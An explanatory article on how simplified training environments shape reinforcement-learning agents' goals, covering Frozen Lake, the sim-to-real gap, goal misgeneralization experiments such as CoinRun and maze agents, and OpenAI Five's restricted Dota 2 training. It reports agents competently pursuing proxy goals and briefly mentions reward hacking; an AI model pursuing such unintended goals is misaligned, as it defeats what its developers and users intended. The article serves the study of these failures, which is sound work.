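# How Simplified Training Environments Shape What AI Agents Learn to Value

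## What counts as a simplified training environment?

A simplified training environment is a setting, usually software, where an AI agent learns by trial and error. It is easier, smaller or cleaner than the setting where people will later use the agent. A robot may practice in a physics simulator before it operates in the physical world. A flight-booking agent may practice on a mock website whose pages always load. Any such difference between practice and use, deliberate or accidental, is a simplification. Lifting a simplification means restoring what the developers left out, either later in training or when they deploy the agent. Because an agent adapts to the environment it practices in, some of what it learns there may not suit other environments.

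### Learning by trial and error in a small game

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a practice game in a widely used software library, is small enough to show all these parts at once.

A player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from the top left corner to the bottom right. Four of the sixteen cells are holes. The state is the full situation at a given moment, which in this game is the cell the player stands on. The observation is what the agent receives about the state. Here it is a number from 0 to 15, but for a robot it might be a blurred camera image that omits much of the state. The four actions are left, down, right and up. The transition rule determines the next state. Because the ice is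 slippery, the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including falling into a hole, earns 0. One attempt is an episode. It terminates when the player reaches the goal or falls into a hole, and a time limit truncates it after 100 moves if neither has happened.

A policy is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. The quickest crossing takes six moves, so with γ = 0.9 the reward at the end is multiplied by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The value function gives the expected discounted total from each state onward under a given policy. A cell next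 to the goal has a high value even though standing on it gives no reward. Many algorithms estimate these values during play and use the estimates to improve the policy.

The game has a switch that turns the slipperiness off, which simplifies the environment without changing the reward. The effect can be calculated from the rules. When the ice isn't slippery, a policy that takes a shortest route always reaches the goal. From the cell just below the start, which has a hole on its right, such a policy may well move down, but on slippery ice that move ends in the hole one time in three. A policy suited to slippery ice pushes left instead, against the edge of the map, so that the player stays put or slides up or down but cannot fall in. Over the whole crossing, one shortest-route policy drops from certain success to about 4.5% once the ice is slippery, while the best policy for slippery ice succeeds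 about 82% of the time if there is no move limit. That cautious policy would fail with the slipperiness off, because it would push against the edge until the 100 moves ran out.

### Two environments and four places where they can differ

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$: states, actions, transition rule, reward function and discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that trains in one place and works in another faces two of these processes, $\mathcal{M}_s$ for the simulated or simplified environment and $\mathcal{M}_r$ for the real one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry this formulation over from robotics to agents built on large language models.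 They take their measure of the gap from Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here π is the policy and ψ is any metric applied in both environments. For success rate, the dry-ice policy's gap is 1 − 0.045 = 0.955.

This number depends on the policy as well as the two environments. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the "reality gap" as the difference between the simulator and the world, and the "performance gap" as the difference in how well a given policy does in each. They regard an exact copy of the world as neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences will transfer anyway. A large performance gap doesn't show what went wrong, because an agent can score badly either when it is disoriented or when it skillfully does the wrong thing.

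Liu and colleagues sort the sources of the gap into four groups by which part of the process differs. Learning to drive provides an example of each.

A driver who has only practiced in clear daylight has had simplified *observations*, because the same road is harder to see at night in the rain. Simulators often supply complete, noise-free signals, whereas real sensors can be blocked or give partial or late readings. Similarly, a language-model agent may train on tidy English requests and then encounter typos, irrelevant text and other languages, which raised error rates in the cases that Liu and colleagues report.

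Developers simplify an agent's *actions* when they delete moves from a game, replace fine control with a few coarse options, or apply an action mask, which blocks certain choices at certain steps. Learning to drive in an automatic car is similar, because the driver never has to choose a gear. A language-model agent acts mainly by calling software tools. It may train with a few clearly distinct tools and then be used with tools that overlap, some of which have misleading names.

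An empty parking lot simplifies the *transitions* because nothing else on it moves. From a single agent's standpoint, everyone else is part of the rule that produces the next state, so removing or scripting other characters changes that rule. OpenAI's restricted version of the video game Dota 2 is an example. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with set motion patterns and basic reactions. A policy can learn to exploit the errors in that representation. Simulated software tools also simplify the transitions by returning a clean answer every time, whereas real tools sometimes time out or return incomplete data.

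The point at which an episode ends also belongs under transitions, because the classical formalism has no separate element for endings. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain that termination is usually represented as a state the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing, and entering that state is a transition. Truncation, by contrast, is a cutoff imposed from outside on a process that could have continued. The four-part scheme has no separate element for starting states either. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, describe a deliberately easier training environment as a second Markov decision process with altered starting states or altered dynamics. It seems reasonable to group starting states with transitions, since both determine which situations the agent meets.

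The last category is the *reward*. A driving instructor who praises neat parking and never mentions fuel or time has simplified what counts as good driving. Liu and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to be accurate but ignore delay and expense, which matter a great deal to whoever pays for the service. Simplifying the reward changes the scoring rule itself, whereas simplifying observations, actions or transitions can leave the reward code unchanged.

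One piece of software can alter several parts of an environment at once. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer around an existing environment that changes what passes between the environment and the agent. In one example, a text-based household task, the agent must "put a clean mug on the desk". A wrapper can wash the mug before the episode begins, so the agent only has to place it. Other wrappers cut the description of the room to two sentences or remove the commands that let the agent jump straight to a location, which makes the task harder. The original success check stays in place, so an agent that washed the mug and an agent that found it clean both pass with the same mark.

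### Why developers simplify

Researchers train robots in simulation partly to save money and time. Collecting experience with real robots takes hardware and human attention and is hard to automate, while modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time. Aljalbout and colleagues also cite safety and repeatability. A simulated fall breaks nothing and injures nobody, and a simulator can replay an experiment under the same conditions, which isn't possible in the real world.

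A less obvious reason to simplify an environment is that many tasks are close to unlearnable in their raw form. An untrained agent on slippery ice falls into a hole in most episodes, gets a reward of 0, and has nothing to learn from. Co-Reyes and colleagues argue that a well-chosen training environment leads a bad early policy into the same kinds of states that a good policy would visit, which are the states worth practicing in.

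Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, measured how much depends on this sort of engineering. They took standard simulated robot tasks, removed one engineered feature at a time from training, and tested every resulting policy in a version with none of the features. A humanoid trained with all of them scored 7,554. It scored 705 when its training episodes no longer ended early after a fall, and 0 when it received the simulator's entire raw state instead of selected and rescaled measurements. But ending episodes early made almost no difference for a four-legged robot (−45 with it, −43 without), although the paper describes it as a significant help in all three tasks.

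Language-model agents can also benefit from simplification. EnvHarness adds help when an agent is struggling and obstacles when it succeeds every time, and Huang and colleagues report improvements of up to 9 percentage points on tasks not used in training. Simplifying therefore doesn't produce worse agents in general, and often the realistic alternative is an agent that has learned nothing. The narrower concern is which of the things an agent learned depend on the simplification, and what happens to them when it is removed.

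### What can happen when the simplification is lifted

Sometimes the agent copes. When it doesn't, it may lose its skill, keep a habit that no longer helps, or competently pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skill in one test and pursued the wrong goal in another. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot always visited the spheres correctly, and following it worked very well. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it had a capability failure, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. In a separate test, they kept the view normal but replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent steered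 around the obstacles and followed this bot as skillfully as it had followed the expert, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but doesn't pursue the intended goal. This failure also lost more reward than the first. Following the wrong bot earned a heavily negative total, while acting at random in that world usually earns 0 or 1.

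The dry-ice walker illustrates the remaining outcome. It still heads for the right corner, so its goal is not obviously wrong, and it has not turned erratic. But it keeps stepping past holes in a way that used to be risk-free. Psychologists call something similar in people a "habit", which *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes as behavior that can persist after its consequences are no longer wanted.

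The distinction between a habit and a goal is partly a matter of definition. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical test for it. The paper's best-known example is an agent in the game CoinRun that runs past the coin to the end of the level. The test compares two probabilities for the agent's recorded path τ through the new environment. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is how probable the path would be if the agent were optimizing some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is how probable it would be under a range of fixed rules that optimize nothing in particular. If reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal. The result depends on which reward functions and fixed rules the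 researchers allow as candidates, and some versions of the calculation are infeasible for realistic agents.

Shah and colleagues add a condition that the test lacks: the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task. Without this condition, a researcher could mistake an agent's inability to do the task for a choice to do something else. Some real cases will still be hard to classify, because a persistent enough habit can look a lot like a goal.

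### What "value" and "silently" mean here

Two senses of "value" matter for agents that learn by reward, one technical and one everyday. In the technical sense, value is the future reward predicted by the value function. In the everyday sense, an agent values whatever its behavior reliably brings about, even when that no longer earns reward. Neither sense implies feelings, wishes or any inner experience. Shah and colleagues define a goal by whether the agent's behavior can be viewed as solving some task well, and they state that the agent need not represent the goal internally or have a "desire" for it.

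Researchers can thus infer what an agent values from what it does when circumstances change and, in many agents, from its value estimates. These two kinds of evidence can disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different stand-ins for the intended goal.

A simplification can shape these values without developers seeing any sign of it during training. The reward code is unchanged, so reviewing it reveals no mistake. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a flaw in the task or its grading. The training score also looks good, and it is accurate, because the dry-ice policy crosses the lake every time and the sphere-visiting agent visited the spheres in the correct order. But the score measures only $\psi_s(\pi)$. As long as the expert bot is present, "visit the spheres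 in the correct order" and "follow the bot" lead to the same path and the same reward, so further training under those conditions cannot distinguish them.

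## Why can a simplified environment teach the wrong goal?

When two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, the reward does not determine which one the agent learns. This was true of the sphere-visiting agent, whose training could not separate following the bot from visiting the spheres in the correct order. The goal an agent learns in such cases depends on the learner's biases, which come from its network's structure and training algorithm, and on chance, such as the network's random starting values. A simplification can create this ambiguity by removing the situations in which the two goals would have led to different actions.

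### A coin at a fork

Suppose an agent walks to a fork and turns left or right, which ends the episode. Picking up a coin earns a reward of 1. If the coin is always on the right, an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes right both earn 1 every time.

Now suppose the designer puts the coin on the left in a share p of the levels. "Go to the coin" still earns 1 on average, while "go right" earns 1 − p. To see how this affects training, take an agent that follows the coin with probability q and otherwise turns right regardless. Its expected reward is

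$$J(q) = q + (1-q)(1-p) = 1 - p(1-q)$$

The slope of J with respect to q is p. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate this kind of slope and adjust the agent in the direction that increases J, so p measures how strongly training pushes the agent toward the coin. At p = 0, training provides no push, and the learner's biases determine q. At p = 0.02, the two goals differ by an average of 0.02 reward per episode. In a batch of 100 episodes, about two distinguish between the goals, and 13% of such batches contain no episodes that do.

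A weak push toward the intended goal can add up over a long run, but training usually stops short of perfection, and an agent that loses 5% of its episodes to clumsy movement has more to gain from moving better than from changing its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this point for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, meaning that an agent can pursue the wrong one perfectly and lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Let β be the share of such levels in use, and let ε be how far below the best possible average a trained agent may fall. If α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use and loses more than βC on average. At the fork, a tolerance of 0.02 is enough for "go right" to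 pass training with p = 0.02. If the coin is then on the left half the time, the agent misses half the coins. The theorem does not establish how often a real algorithm finds such a policy.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy for the intended goal must correlate with that goal during training but diverge from it later. Neither condition is rare, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on the learner's biases. The network is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy's features are easier to learn or if it provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

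The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from examples of human choices. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that infers Alice's flight preferences from two past bookings. Both times she took a nonstop night flight over alternatives that all had a stop. Alice dislikes stops (weight −5), night flights (−3) and high prices (−1). Weights of −5, +2 and +1 fit both bookings equally well, but an assistant that infers them will choose expensive night flights for her. Neither booking involved a choice between two nonstop flights, where the two sets of weights would lead to different choices.

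### CoinRun, two mazes and a surplus of keys

Experiments in 2021 and 2022 first demonstrated the problem in trained agents. Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Their agents were small networks by today's standards, saw only the pixels on the screen, and typically trained on 100,000 levels.

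In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it was on the way. They report that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds. To illustrate a capability failure, they altered the contrast of the image, which corrupted what the agent saw.

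The agent might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the value estimates from the same training were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and adding or removing a coin did not change them significantly. The agent's actions therefore matched the goal "move right", while its value estimates matched "reach the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this kind of case to illustrate goal misgeneralization, and describes an agent that went to the coin's original location. In CoinRun, that description fits the value estimates better than it fits the agent's movements.

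In the first maze experiment, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was not obviously a mistake, because the goal in training could have been either yellow things or lines, and other networks tend to favor shape.

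In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how much reward the agent could earn. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its own inventory display. Collecting keys and opening chests never earned identical reward, because a key alone earned nothing, but during training collecting keys had always been a useful step toward reward.

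### How much variety settles the goal

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels with different layouts, but it did not learn to seek the coin because the coin was always at the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in up to 20% of the levels. The failure became less frequent as that share rose, and randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced it.

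That is a weaker signal than the fork example suggests, since a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's route anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original training and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. If the randomized training levels were similar, the agent missed at most about 0.41 × 0.02, or 0.008, coins per episode by running right. Even a difference this small, repeated over a long training run, can apparently change what the agent pursues.

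Shah and colleagues tried another kind of variety, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level. The maze agents needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

Later measurements show that 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three new mazes and varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal, from 0.001% to 10%. The cheese was usually in a corner in one maze and on a dish in another, and the third maze was a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent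 this. Minimax regret training, which seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, often prevented it with smaller shares. A developer therefore can't assume that a few varied levels have taught the agent the intended goal, and has to test it in levels where the candidate goals lead to different behavior.

### Following the expert under a correct reward

Researchers designed the CoinRun and maze tests to produce this failure. Shah and colleagues say the same of many of their own examples, and they note that such cases are weak evidence of how common the failure is. The agent that followed an expert bot around a set of colored spheres is more informative about this, because its developers were trying to build an agent that learns by watching others, not to produce the failure. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022),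 which introduced the agent, lists the failure among the system's limitations.

The reward in this case was correct. It depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, so staying close to the bot earned nothing in itself. The reward function still penalized every mistake after the researchers switched to the bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order.

The bots in training were always right, so the agent was never penalized for following one. In some episodes the expert bot vanished partway through, which taught the agent to remember the route and continue alone, but gave it no practice with a bad guide. Being able to observe the penalties did not help, probably because an agent that accurately follows a perfect guide never gets the chance to learn that a penalty is a reason to stop following.

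The reward was correct, but it wasn't the only thing shaping the network. Training also included an auxiliary objective that trained the agent to predict the bot's position relative to its own. This objective did not reward following the bot, but it may have made the bot's position an especially easy feature for the policy to use.

Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a test that involved no reward. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then computed an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before it answered, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. The examples fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

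### A wrong goal or a brittle rule?

In each of these cases, a network learned a pattern that held in training and then stopped holding. This is usually called poor robustness, and Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as one kind of robustness failure. A skeptic could say that the word "goal" adds nothing to that description. It is still disputed whether the agent pursues an outcome or repeats a response, and the two predict different behavior. An agent following a brittle rule such as "press right and jump" makes the same movements everywhere. An agent that pursues an outcome changes its movements when the route changes, even if that means moving away from the target for a while. It should also choose consistently between targets, and if its network keeps track of where the target is, altering that internal record should redirect it.

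CoinRun provides only weak evidence of a goal by this standard. Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a script that cycled at random through three rightward moves. The script collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less often than the agent, and the researchers think the difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding obstacles. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Their paper promotes their own company's remedy, which gave them a reason to emphasize the standard agent's failure. But Shah and colleagues got a similar result when they made the coin invisible and the agent's reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues, using a different baseline, found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. The coin evidently had little influence.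 The end of the level may not have been the agent's goal either, because "keep moving right" would also explain why it ran through the permeable wall.

The maze agent's behavior is harder to explain as a fixed pattern of movement, because the walls differ in every maze and the way to the upper right corner can lead down or left. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the upper right. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so it had not learned to ignore cheese. Three measures of distance predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the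 researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent more strongly when it was visually close.

The researchers then looked inside the network and found that the activity of eleven of the 128 channels at a point partway through it tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 values often sent the agent toward the corresponding spot in the maze, although this method could not send it to some spots.

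This is good evidence that the network represented a target and used it to steer, which a fixed movement rule would not do. But that target was the cheese, the intended goal. Mini and colleagues did not isolate a matching representation of the corner, so the evidence that the corner was a goal is still behavioral. The agent may have had two goals and pursued one or the other depending on the maze, or it may have had one goal and a general tendency to move toward the upper right.

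In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether such agents choose consistently. They trained 108 maze agents to seek particular colored shapes, some with one target and others with two in sequence. They then offered every agent 276 pairings of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained on. For each agent, they calculated one score per object from three quarters of the pairings and used the scores to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. Unrelated reactions would be unlikely to produce this result, but a simple attraction to familiar features could, and the agents did tend to pursue objects that shared features with their training targets. The experiment covered only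 one type of network and trained each agent once.

Langosco and colleagues tried to settle such questions formally with a statistical test that compares goals with fixed rules as explanations of an agent's path. They ran it on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the correct goal. It gave 0.0674 to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The researchers had scripted these paths to imitate each kind of failure, so the result supports the test but doesn't show how it would classify the CoinRun agent. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the researchers' definition of goal misgeneralization also doesn't specify how low the reward must be to count as low.

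Researchers have tried other ways to measure the distinction in language-model agents. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow, so an agent can count as fully goal-directed even on a task it does imperfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also probes how the agent internally represents its surroundings and plans, because an agent may fail from inability or behave well for the wrong reason. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavior nor internal states can provide an objective measure.

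Even if that argument is right, the distinction between losing skill and misdirecting it matters in practice because the two failures need different fixes. An agent that fails when the image contrast changes may need practice with more varied images. The CoinRun agent had already practiced on 100,000 levels and become skillful, but it lacked levels that placed the coin away from the end. Adding more of the same variety could even do harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making skills more robust without correcting the goal may lead to worse outcomes, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more capably.

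## What did OpenAI Five learn from a restricted version of Dota 2?

OpenAI Five was an AI system that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Training began in a much reduced version of the game, and the developers restored missing parts as it continued. They published the dates of many of these changes, the results of matches against professionals, and descriptions of several unwanted habits the system developed. The rules, the opponents and the amount of training often changed together, so this record isn't a controlled experiment.

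Each team defends a base in one corner of a square map, and three paths called lanes connect the bases. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Heroes earn gold, partly by killing the small computer-controlled soldiers that march along the lanes, and spend it on items that a courier can carry to them. They can place wards to see parts of the map that would otherwise be hidden, and they can fight Roshan, a powerful creature that belongs to neither team, for an item called the Aegis.

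*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the system. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and each made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Winning earned a reward of 5, and a list of other rewards and penalties covered things such as gold, buildings and deaths. The team wrote this list at the start of the project and made only minor changes to it afterward, so the changes over the following months were mostly to the game.

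### What OpenAI left out

When OpenAI (2018) announced in June 2018 that Five had begun to beat amateur teams, it explained that most of the restrictions covered parts of the game the developers had not yet integrated. It also acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. OpenAI lifted several restrictions in July and others later.

| Restriction in June 2018 | What became of it |
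|---|---|
| Both teams played the same five heroes | A pool of 18 heroes from July 2018, and 17 in the final version, out of 117 |
| No wards and no Roshan | Restored in July 2018 |
| No invisibility | Restored by August 2018 |
| Five invulnerable couriers per team, one for each hero | One courier that could die, from August 17 or 18, 2018 |
| No Bottle or Divine Rapier (two items) | Restored in October and November 2018 |
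| No summoned units or illusions (copies of a hero) | Never fully restored |

The hero pool shrank from 18 to 17 because a game update had significantly changed one hero's abilities. The final version also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, because they would have added technical complexity. Throughout the project, hand-written scripts rather than the network bought items and steered the courier.

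Berner and colleagues made these changes by the usual engineering practice of starting with something simple and adding to it, and did not plan their order as a course of lessons. One early addition, placing wards, exposed a gap in Five's skill. At first, a single network output chose both where to walk and where to put a ward, and Five often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. OpenAI (2018) suspected that the output was devoted mainly to movement, and split it in two.

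### Five couriers and constant attack

In an ordinary game, a badly wounded hero has to break off an attack and heal. With five invulnerable couriers, one for each hero, heroes could have healing items delivered and keep pushing toward the enemy base. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) credits the extra couriers with producing Five's "signature high-pressure playstyle". Many observers felt the result did not look like real Dota.

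This explanation is plausible, and it requires no change in the reward, since the couriers made it easier to stay in a fight. But it is the developers' interpretation of what they saw, not the result of comparing two agents that differed only in their couriers. The rewards for gold, kills and buildings may also have contributed, and Berner and colleagues think they probably influenced Five's style. In a small experiment, they trained an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. From watching its games, they judged that it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

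Five's later matches show that it could win quickly without the extra couriers. In August 2018, with the extra couriers, it beat strong human teams in 17 to 25 minutes and lost to them in 36 to 49. After they were removed, its three wins over the professional Team Lithium in October took between 32 and 49 minutes, but from January to April 2019 it won nine games against professionals in an average of about 27 minutes. By then Five was much better trained and its opponents were different, so the comparison can't show how much the couriers had mattered.

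### One courier, then two defeats

OpenAI switched to a single mortal courier four or five days before Five's first match at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. Five lost that match, on August 22, 2018, to the professional team paiN Gaming in about 52 minutes. The next day it lost to a group of Chinese star players in about 46 minutes. OpenAI had expected the switch to weaken Five temporarily, but did not believe it caused the losses. The company thought Five needed more training and bug fixes, and that the remaining scripts should be removed.

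The best evidence for OpenAI's view is a private match on August 9, when Five still had its extra couriers. It lost two games out of three to Team Secret, another professional team, so it could lose to top players even under the rules it had trained with. Five also faced much stronger opponents at The International than at its public exhibition earlier that month, where it had won two games out of three. A third party chose the heroes at The International, whereas Five had selected its own in the two exhibition games it won. In the exhibition game it lost, the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

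Later results fit the explanation that Five needed more training. In October it beat Team Lithium three times, twice with the heroes from The International. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in both games of a best-of-three match. By then, according to OpenAI, Five had trained with eight times as much computing power as the version from The International, and it won 99.9% of games against that version. But Five also spent those additional months practicing with a single courier, so if it had lost because it kept attacking as though more healing items were on the way, the same training would have corrected that too.

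Other changes in the same week make the defeats still harder to interpret. The developers moved Five to a new version of Dota 2 with new items and abilities on August 17, and the next day they removed some observations they labeled "cheating". In the final days, they also made several hurried changes to the learning rate, which controls how far each update alters the network. Berner and colleagues later put this episode in an appendix called "Bloopers". A direct test would have been to play the network saved just before the courier change against the same opponents under both courier rules. OpenAI's announcement reports no such test, so whether the couriers contributed to the defeats remains unknown.

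### Roshan and the single lane

The agents avoided Roshan for a different reason. Berner and colleagues explain that the agents were too weak to kill the creature early in training, and by the time they were strong enough, they had already learned never to go near it. They stayed away even though the reward favored killing it. In the published list, a team earns 5 for gaining the Aegis, which Roshan drops when killed, and the same amount for winning the game. However, every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks by 40% every ten minutes, which would reduce the Aegis reward to 1.8 twenty minutes into the game.

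An agent that stays away from Roshan gets no new evidence about how a fight would go. Random exploration is unlikely to provide any, because killing Roshan takes a long run of consistent choices. Suppose a kill takes 100 consecutive decisions to attack, a single lapse ruins the attempt, and the agent attacks with probability 0.9 each time. It will succeed with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about once in 38,000 attempts. If Roshan has a tenth of its usual health, so ten decisions are enough, the agent will succeed 35% of the time.

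OpenAI applied this principle by setting Roshan's health at random between zero and its normal value in each training game, so the agents sometimes met a Roshan that was very easy to kill. The network also received information about Roshan's health, which allowed it to learn when a fight was worth starting. Berner and colleagues describe the problem and the remedy but do not report measurements of how the agents' behavior changed. If their account is right, weak agents had learned to avoid Roshan because they met it at full strength, and the simplification corrected that habit.

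The developers also noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes don't improve, although a very different one would do better. Grouping up brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to some of the lanes and penalizing it for leaving them before a randomly chosen point in the game. The published penalty is 0.15 per second, so about seven seconds in the wrong lane equaled the direct penalty for dying.

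When the team later trained agents with and without lane assignments, the assignments provided little benefit. That makes it doubtful that the penalty solved the problem. The original observation may still have been correct, since agents can reach similar strength with different styles, and the game and the training system had changed in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much of a fault grouping was. OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, which introduced the lane assignments, lists a joint push by all five heroes among the high-level strategies that Five had mastered. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system for a similar game, Honor of Kings, built by researchers at the game's publisher, Tencent. It notes that human teams commonly open by spreading out over three lanes, which the system seldom did. The system still beat professional teams,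 and some of them borrowed from its play. An unusual distribution of heroes therefore does not by itself show that an agent has learned something wrong.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

The small hero pool was the largest restriction left in the final version. To measure how much a larger pool would slow training, Berner and colleagues trained separate agents with pools of up to 80 heroes, drawing both teams at random from the pool for every game. They tested all the agents with only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The agent with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than the one with 17, which by their definition of speed means it needed about 1.25 times as many updates to reach the same level.

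Berner and colleagues concluded that a full-length run with the larger pool of heroes would probably reach similar skill with only modestly more training. They cautioned that the experiment covered only the very early stages of training, when agents are still learning basics that apply to any hero.

OpenAI had less success when it tried to add heroes to the pool of an already skilled agent. After The International, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Five played the new heroes at roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April 2019. OpenAI had no time to investigate, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that Five might need more time to play the new heroes as well as those it had already mastered.

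Tencent's results also suggest that the difficulty grows as agents become more skilled. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, and with 40 there are about 214 billion. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of training on hero pools of different sizes. One method drew teams at random from the start, as OpenAI had. It reached the target level after 192 hours with 20 heroes, but with 40 it was still 400 rating points short after 480 hours. At that gap, the weaker side would win about one game in eleven on average.

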